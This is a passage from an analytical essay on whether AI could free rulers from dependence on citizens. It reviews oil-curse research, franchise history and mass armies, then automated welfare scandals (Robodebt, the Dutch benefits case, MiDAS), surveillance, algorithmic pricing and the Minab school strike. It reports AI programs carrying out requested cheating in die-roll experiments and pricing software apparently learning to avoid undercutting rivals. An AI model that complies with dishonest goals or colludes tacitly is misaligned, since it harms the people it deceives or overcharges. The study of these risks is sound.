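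Ross also looked for the reasons behind the oil effect. Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Lower taxes, the part of the argument closest to the intelligence curse, therefore explained only a modest share of the effect. Allowing for military spending reduced the estimate by 6 per cent. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have significantly more soldiers.

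In a footnote, Ross reported that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's 2011 article *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* centers on such comparisons. A country's history might both keep it autocratic and stop it from developing industries other than oil, so that oil would seem to cause autocracy when it did not. Comparing Venezuela's years of high oil income with its years of low oil income removes the effect of any such cause that stays constant.

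Haber and Menaldo collected data going back to 1800 and examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Higher resource income went with less democracy in 8 countries, more democracy in 19, and no clear change in 26. When they analyzed 163 countries together, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and agreed about the period before the 1970s. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person, and foreign companies later kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, many governments seized those companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, the effect should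 appear only after this change.

It does appear then. The table shows the yearly chance that a country became democratic. Countries with more than $100 of oil income per person count as oil producers.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, an autocracy without oil would have had about a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic over 22 years, compared with about 29 per cent for one with oil. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic on average, but much less so than other countries, during a period when democracy was spreading quickly. Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparisons could not show this gap because they included only countries with resources.

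The size of the effect is less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100, assuming the effect begins after 1980, or by 4.7 points, assuming it begins after 1984. Even with the later date, they calculate that oil explains only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of the changes over time in the affected countries' scores. They also say they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

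The timing of oil discoveries gives better evidence of causation, because it depends partly on luck. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) found that giant oil and gas discoveries cut an autocrat's risk of being overthrown by 30 to 50 per cent. For an autocrat who faces a 10 per cent risk each year, that would raise the chance of lasting a decade from about 35 per cent to between 48 and 60 per cent. But a ruler who falls may lose power to another autocrat, so a longer reign does not always mean the public has lost a chance of democracy.

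Other researchers think the curse is mostly confined to one region. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the evidence depends overwhelmingly on the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the smallest of these create survivorship bias, which could happen if oil helped tiny monarchies survive as separate countries while similar ones without oil disappeared, leaving nothing to compare them with. After correcting for this bias, they found no evidence of a curse. They also point out that Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers with long-standing dictatorships, became democratic around the end of the twentieth century. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

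Together, these studies give the intelligence curse some support. Oil money probably helps some autocrats stay in power, at least when they control it themselves, but there is little sign that it usually turns a democracy into a dictatorship.

### Why Norway differs

Norway is the usual counterexample. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its economy, yet it was and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, decades before the discovery of the country's first large oilfield in 1969. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil makes autocracies less likely to become democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies.

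Norway was also fairly rich before it found oil. In Ross's model, a discovery that brings in $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score by 0.93 points in a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 points if the average income is $8,000. After finding oil, Norway put most of the revenue into a national fund and limited how much of it the government could spend each year, so the government has continued to tax its citizens heavily.

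Norway's experience is partly reassuring for people in today's democracies, since it suggests that voters and courts can keep control of a windfall if they are strong enough before it arrives. But most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the government still needs their work and taxes, so Norway's experience can't show what happens when a democracy stops needing its people.

Being democratic first does not always work either. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while living largely on oil, and Smith and Waldner describe one scholar's argument that oil helped keep that democracy stable. After 1999, however, President Hugo Chávez weakened the courts and other checks on his power, and high oil prices helped pay for his popularity. Guyana may provide a newer test. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that its oil boom has not transformed its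 politics as the resource curse predicts, but Guyana has produced oil only since 2019.

### Why rulers extended the vote

Duvenaud's argument is also about how ordinary people first gained power. In the best-known economic theory, elites shared power more because they feared ordinary people than because they needed them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but people had little reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed.

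Suppose workers can threaten a revolt in only one year out of five, and a successful revolt would be worth 5 a year to them. If the elite promises 10 a year but pays only while the threat lasts, workers get an average of 2 a year, so they do better by revolting while they can. The vote is harder to take back than a payment, so if it lets workers secure 6 every year, they have no reason to revolt.

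Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using data on European voting reforms from 1820 to 1938. Unrest at home is a poor measure of the threat of revolution, because people may protest when they already expect a reform, so they looked at revolutionary events in other countries. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after these events. This supports the theory, but news of a revolution abroad could also spread democratic ideas or encourage reformers, and those effects are hard to separate from governments' fear of revolution.

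Fear of revolt can protect people whose labour is losing its value. In 1830, farm workers across southern England began smashing the threshing machines that had taken their winter work, in the Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth (2020) found more unrest in places that had adopted the machines. Aidt and Franck (2015) found that areas near the riots gave more support to pro-reform candidates in the 1831 election, which led to the Great Reform Act of 1832.

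Machines were making these workers less necessary, yet their riots frightened the people in power and helped to bring about reform. The workers themselves gained little. Soldiers and courts defeated them, the government hanged 19 and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and the Act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men.

Neither fear of revolution nor the need for workers explains every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a long petition campaign, with no serious prospect of revolution. Campaigners had persuaded enough politicians that excluding women was unfair, or that supporting them would win votes. If ideas about fairness and competition between parties can extend rights, they may also help preserve them when rulers need people less.

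### Mass armies

The need for soldiers fits Duvenaud's argument better. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most when they mobilised large armies. The top rate of American income tax, for instance, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue that when governments conscripted poorer men to fight, people thought it fair for the rich to pay more. In earlier work on inheritance taxes, they found that mass war had much more effect than extending the vote.

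This is good evidence that governments make concessions to people whose military service they need. It is weaker evidence about why people got the vote, because Scheve and Stasavage mainly studied taxes. Some voting reforms fit the pattern. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War, and Swedish campaigners before the war had demanded "one man, one vote, one gun". But Prussia conscripted men for a century while giving the votes of the rich far more weight, and the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history without allowing free elections.

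The end of mass armies partly tests what happens when rulers no longer need their citizens as soldiers. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato showed in 2014 that railways had made huge armies practical and that missiles and precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of western Europe followed over the next few decades. None of these countries took the vote away from the men it no longer conscripted. Taxes on the rich did fall, however. The top American income tax rate went from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988.

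People therefore kept the vote after governments stopped needing them as soldiers, but lost some of the policies that had come with it. New economic ideas and global competition for investment also helped lower tax rates, so the end of conscription may explain only part of the fall. These governments still needed people's work and taxes, so the vote's survival does not show that it would last if governments no longer needed people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

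### When people refuse to obey

Citizens can also protect themselves by refusing to cooperate. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. It reported that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, including relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials, and were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides or stopped obeying orders.

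The comparison does not prove cause and effect, because people may choose peaceful methods when a government already looks weak, and the data leave out movements that the police crushed before they grew large. Still, many individual cases suggest that soldiers' loyalty matters. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the armies of Tunisia and Egypt would not fire on the crowds to save their presidents, and both presidents fell. In Syria, most of the army's elite units remained loyal, and the president stayed in power for another 13 years.

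Nonviolent campaigns have since become less successful. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign had fallen from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population, and Chenoweth thought campaigners relied too much on street protests and too little on strikes. Governments had also learned better ways to divide and discourage opponents. Most of this happened before AI could have had much effect, so a low success rate in the 2030s would not in itself show that AI had weakened protest.

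Chenoweth at first found no campaign that failed after at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak, but later identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011 to 2014. Both were oil monarchies whose rulers had help from foreign troops. Bahrain's government also recruited many of its police from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan, and employers dismissed thousands of workers who had joined strikes or protests. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that a large protest is less effective when a ruler relies little on the protesters' taxes and can find soldiers elsewhere.

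Refusal can stop coup plotters as well as rulers. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle broadcast an order to soldiers not to obey them. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, many refused to help the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

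One person's refusal often does not stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him, and other commanders carried out the order. A refusal matters most when many people join it or when the ruler cannot replace the person who refuses. Singh's work also suggests that soldiers' decisions depend on what they expect others to do, so an army can switch quickly between obedience and refusal.

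### How much of this applies to AI

A ruler with oil revenue can rely less on taxes, but he still needs oil workers, soldiers and clerks. Iran's shah had enormous oil revenue and, as Ross notes, spent much of it on his armed forces. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports. In February 1979, the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell.

AI could eventually replace all three groups, which has never happened before. Bahrain probably comes closest among the cases here, but its foreign police and allied troops were still people, who could demand better pay, go home or refuse an order. The table compares the main cases.

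| Case | What the government needed less | Who could still refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1978–79 | Taxes | Oil workers, soldiers, officials | The shah fell |
| Bahrain, 2011–14 | Taxes and local police | Foreign police, allied troops, officials | The king stayed |
| Norway since the 1970s | Some taxes | Workers, soldiers, officials | Democracy continued |
| Western countries after conscription | Large numbers of soldiers | Taxpayers, workers, officials | The vote survived, but taxes on the rich fell |

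The missing case could make history look too reassuring. Suppose taxpayers, soldiers and clerks each have an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping an abusive ruler. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 87.5 per cent. If oil makes taxpayers unnecessary, the chance falls only to 75 per cent. Replacing the soldiers with AI then lowers it to 50 per cent, and replacing the clerks as well lowers it to zero. A researcher who studied only oil states would see a drop of 12.5 points and might conclude that dependence on citizens hardly matters.

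But the comparison with oil states could also be too pessimistic. Most of the countries that showed the resource curse were already autocracies when the oil money arrived, and many were poor. Andersen and Ross found the curse only after governments had taken control of the oil profits. Income from AI may instead go to many companies in several countries, which could leave each ruler with less of it but could also make the companies' owners more powerful. If AI makes food, housing and medicine much cheaper, governments would also need less goodwill to provide them. Gulf rulers already give their citizens a comfortable life without much political power, and rulers who no longer needed their citizens' work might still show some of that generosity.

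The order in which governments automate their functions with AI could matter as much as how many they automate. A state with automated tax offices and a human army would resemble Iran in 1978, and its ruler would still have to worry about whether soldiers would fire on a crowd. If the state automated its army first, officials and workers could still strike, but the ruler could use force against them without needing soldiers who were willing to shoot.

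## Records of automated systems in governments and markets

Several governments have let software calculate debts, look for fraud or suggest military targets, though none has yet handed a whole army or tax office to machines. Inquiries, court cases and a few statistical studies have recorded the results. Much of this software was simple automation, which follows rules that people wrote, and only some of it was AI that learns from data.

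### Robodebt in Australia

Australia reduces a person's unemployment benefit according to what they earn each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with figures their employers had given the tax office. The employers' figures often covered a whole year. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the department's software divided the employer's figure evenly across the period and treated the result as that person's income in every fortnight.

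Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. The software spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and assigns A$500 of income to each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, she appears to owe A$200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,600 in total, when she actually owes nothing.

The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was not AI, because it did not learn from data. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about the income averaging in 2017, recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

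A Royal Commission investigated Robodebt, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when they needed them. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. People now had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

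Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed a document that mentioned the need for new legislation. Weeks later, the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. In 2017 officials at first gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman only a newer, more favourable legal opinion, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that people owed them. The department ignored what this meant for other debts, which was easier to do because the decisions were not published. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case. This was almost five years after the lawyers'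 warning and almost three years after newspapers had widely reported false debts.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. The government paid A$112 million more in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will wait until at least mid-2028 for their share. Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion.

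No official has faced prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman. The commission said it lacked enough admissible evidence to refer either of them to prosecutors, and it cleared four other people. Morrison was one of the four, because a minister is entitled to rely on his department's advice, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the decision as clearing him of misleading cabinet. This is a case of hidden information, because officials kept what they knew from their principals,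 though the document Morrison had signed gave him a reason to ask.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used AI, but people made the harshest decisions. The authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest. If a parent hadn't paid all of her share, or had even just missed a signature, officials often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €9,000, and the parent paid €500 of the €1,000 she owed. She would have owed €450 if officials had reduced the allowance in proportion, but under the "all or nothing" approach she owed €9,000.

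The law did not require this. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) found that the government's lawyer had recommended in 2009 that officials judge each case on its merits. He called the stricter approach only "arguable", but the authority chose it, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Parliament had also left out a clause allowing exceptions for hardship, after the cabinet argued in effect that the benefits office should run like a machine.

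AI helped officials choose whom to investigate. A risk model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, then scored new ones on several dozen indicators. Staff checked the applications it flagged. One indicator used nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority judged discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) points out that even a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

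But officials also stopped payments to every parent who used a childcare provider they suspected. They called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no data to support that figure. In one case involving 232 families, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the provider, yet the parents still faced demands. The authority had a financial reason to be strict, since it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments.

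Several ministers each knew part of what was happening. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from victims in 2013 and 2014. Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister, heard in late 2014 that the approach could ruin parents financially. In 2017, a month after the National Ombudsman had described the damage to the 232 families, Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering. He later called that answer idiotic. A specialist at the benefits office had argued for compensation that March, but nobody told Wiebes. The "all or nothing" approach ended in 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service* records that the government stepped down over the inquiry's report.

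Many families were ruined, and *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024) reports that hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, according to a government letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). By the end of 2025, the state had paid just over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 per parent, according to answers published by the upper house (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply about 42,000 recognised victims.

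NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the whole recovery operation is approaching €12 billion. The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling claims for further damage was completing about 300 a month instead of the 675 it needed to. The cost may still grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) ask the government about a November 2026 ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

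### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Like Robodebt, it was rule-based. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over 13 weeks. When the figures disagreed, the agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a fault in importing data that led the agency to often accuse people on incomplete records.

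MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud over nearly two years. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined the 22,427 cases that the system had decided without any human involvement, and that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, so the state had falsely accused more than 20,000 people. Staff had played some part in most of the other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5 per cent for the later cases the agency had reviewed so far that year.

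This is the closest the three scandals come to a comparison of software and people. It suggests that human involvement helped, but that a process involving people could still be wrong almost half the time. The agency may have sent different kinds of cases to staff, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference.

The courts could have caught the problem sooner. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the finding of fraud was upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, but that poor notices prevented many people from appealing in time. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) notes that the agency promised in autumn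 2015 to have employees check the system's findings. The agency later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

### What automation added

The three systems automated different parts of the work.

| Case | How the agency chose people | Who or what decided they owed money | Who had to prove their case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Data-matching software | Software, unless the person gave an accepted explanation | The person |
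| Dutch childcare benefits | A learning model, or suspicion of a childcare provider | Officials | The parent |
| MiDAS | Data-matching software | Software, with staff involved in some cases | The person |

Automation clearly added scale and speed in Australia. The department could not have sent 20,000 notices a week if staff had still checked every file, and the expected savings depended on taking staff out of that step. The Dutch scandal shows that officials can also harm tens of thousands of people, but that took years, which left more time for somebody to notice.

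Governments can reverse the burden of proof without a computer. In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office demanded decades of documents from people who had come legally from the Caribbean, and it wrongly detained or deported some who could not supply them. In Robodebt, however, the reversal helped make automation cheap, because asking claimants for payroll records costs the department almost nothing, while getting them from employers takes staff time.

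There is less evidence that software made it unclear who was to blame. Australian officials concealed legal advice and Dutch ministers failed to ask obvious questions, but both failures also happen without software. Software did make decisions harder to challenge, because Robodebt notices did not explain how the debt arose. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms they use and give people a clear way to seek a review. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions.

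Uniform errors are at least easier to undo, as one would expect from Caputo's argument about correcting a single system. Once the Australian government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could find every debt calculated that way. Dutch officials had to examine more than 69,000 applications individually and finished six years after the "all or nothing" approach ended. The comparison somewhat overstates Australia's advantage, because refunding a debt is simpler than putting a price on the loss of a home, and Australia has yet to carry out its individual assessments.

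These cases fit the amplification claim fairly well. The motives were old, and courts, journalists and parliaments eventually stopped the schemes. But these institutions acted very slowly, and in Australia the Ombudsman and the tribunal were ineffective for years. Most of that weakness came from dishonest officials and unpublished decisions rather than from software.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

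Rulers can also buy AI to protect themselves from the public. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues studied this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They used news data to identify 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of facial-recognition software.

Local governments bought more facial recognition software, and more high-resolution cameras, in the quarter after unrest in their area. Because the buyers had more unrest to begin with, simply comparing them with places that bought little would not show whether the software reduced later protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are and which local officials do not control. Weather that makes protests more likely led to a smaller increase in unrest in areas that had already bought more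 facial recognition.

Firms that won facial-recognition contracts also benefited, producing about 49 per cent more software over the next two years than they had before. Some of this software was for private customers, so public money spent on controlling protest also helped the firms compete elsewhere.

This is stronger evidence for the concentrated-power claim than the welfare cases, because the software weakened one of the public's remaining checks on its rulers. But this happened in a country without competitive national elections, and Beraja and colleagues could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. Protest also remained possible despite the cameras. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

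### Software that sets prices

Pricing software can reduce what customers gain by switching sellers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and colleagues studied German petrol stations, which must by law report every price change. They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for stations that abruptly changed their behaviour, for example by altering prices more often or responding faster to rivals. Many did so around 2017, when such software became widely available.

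Average margins rose by about 9 per cent after a station with local competitors adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby rival, though software that merely predicted demand better should have helped them too. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28 per cent, enough to raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10.2 cents. The increase took about a year to appear, which would be consistent with the software gradually learning that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. The version of the study published in 2024 reported the same pattern.

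Stations that adopt pricing software might differ from those that don't, so Assad and colleagues used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict which ones would adopt it. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the result is right, the software can lead drivers to pay more even when no manager has agreed to fix prices. That is hard to address under competition law, which mostly prohibits agreements.

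Lawyers had stronger grounds to challenge American rent-setting software, because the leading supplier, RealPage, collected private lease data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that the practice cost tenants in affected flats about $70 a month on average. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and reached a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, but agreed to stop using competitors' recent private data and to accept a monitor. In a separate class action, more than two dozen landlords and managers agreed to pay over $141 million. Meanwhile, a California court ruled for another supplier, Yardi, finding that its software did not use other landlords' confidential data. Because the main cases ended in settlements, no court decided how much the software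 had raised rents.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

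By March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had connected the strike with the military's growing use of AI. The military uses Maven, a system supplied by Palantir, to help choose targets. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that had once taken analysts hours. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the same report, adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

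Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. Both could be right if, for example, a database listed a school as a military building, the software processed the entry correctly and a person approved the result. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reported that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Even if many people shared that work, they may not have examined each target closely.

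The dispute here covers all three delegations that governments change when they adopt AI: between analysts and the software, between commanders and analysts, and between the military and its supplier. The Pentagon could settle much of it by publishing the findings of the investigation it opened in March, for which it interviewed service members. Newsweek reported that it had still not released them by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review.

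Armies made similar mistakes before they had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials relied on outdated maps and picked the wrong building. Maven might have sped up the targeting in Minab, which would have meant more targets and less time to discover that a record was old. Secrecy about the findings is an older problem, and it prevents the public from learning whether the software contributed at all.

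### Software that catches officials

Some people have used automation to monitor officials instead. Volunteers in the Brazilian project Serenata de Amor created Rosie, a program that searches politicians' expense claims. In one week in January 2017, they checked claims that Rosie had flagged and reported 629 of them, from 216 members of the lower house, to the house's administration. The claims totaled about 379,000 reais, or roughly 600 reais each on average. Rosie could find many small irregularities quickly, but the volunteers could not make anyone repay the money, because that decision belonged to the house itself.

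Official auditors have more power and may gain more from AI. Brazil's federal auditors inspected municipalities chosen by lottery, which gave researchers corruption findings for a random sample. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to predict those findings from municipal budgets. In their simulations, auditors who followed the model would find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random selection would, with the same number of inspections.

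More detection would probably change behaviour somewhat. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption in Brazilian municipalities by 8 per cent. But the doubled detection rate comes from old data on mayors who did not know that a model would analyse their budgets. Once mayors knew, some would rearrange their accounts to look honest, much as Peterson expects officials to learn what passes an AI review.

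Newer tools have received more publicity than evaluation. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. That December, prosecutors had the director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusation does not concern Diella's decisions, but it shows that a government that automates procurement must still trust the people who build and run the system.

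### What case records leave out

Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and MiDAS are well documented because they became scandals. Governments don't hold inquiries into software that pays the right benefit on time. Publicity may also favour automated failures over human ones, because thousands of people can receive the same mistaken letter in the same month. If both kinds of programme went badly wrong equally often, but the automated failures were three times as likely to reach the newspapers, inquiries would cover three automated failures for every human one, and readers would wrongly conclude that automation was more dangerous.

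The opposite error is also possible, because governments may never discover a system's mistakes if they are small, scattered or confined to people who seldom complain. Rosie's successes and the Brazilian audit model could mislead in the same way, since people who build a tool that catches nobody have little reason to write about it.

The records also rarely show how well people did the same job. Australian officials sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, but nobody measured how often those older debts were wrong. The Dutch inquiry can show that the risk model discriminated, but not whether officials choosing files by hand would have discriminated less. In a fair test, independent auditors would check random samples of decisions made by officials and by automated systems. Australia could have done something like this in 2015, when it ran a pilot and then a manual version of Robodebt. The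 department launched the online system nationwide the next year without properly evaluating either.

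## Experiments on people who use or talk to AI

Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with a person, a machine or neither. This allows a fairer comparison of people and machines than case records do, though on a small scale. Such experiments have tested whether AI carries out orders that human subordinates would refuse, whether it changes political opinions, and how it affects people's sense of control over government.

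### Asking a machine to cheat

Many abuses of office need a subordinate's help. An official who wants false figures usually has to ask someone to produce them, and the plan can fail if the official is unwilling to ask or the subordinate refuses. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied both the asking and the response.

In the main task, participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who reported a six every time would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a program, in one of three ways, to report for them.

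| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| General goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

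In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when they have to spell out the lie. Telling a program to report a six when the die shows a one is plainly dishonest, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine. The design may exaggerate the difference, because only one of the dial's seven settings was purely for accuracy. People choosing at random would have picked it about 14 per cent of the time.

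Senior officials and managers seldom write explicit rules. They set targets, as Australian ministers did when they counted on savings from measures that included Robodebt. A manager who tells an AI system to "increase recoveries" is therefore in much the same position as the participants who used the dial. Politicians can already gain deniability by delegating to expert staff, but staff may ask exactly what the politician wants.

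### Who carries out the order

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, and people didn't ask AI agents to cheat more often than they asked humans.

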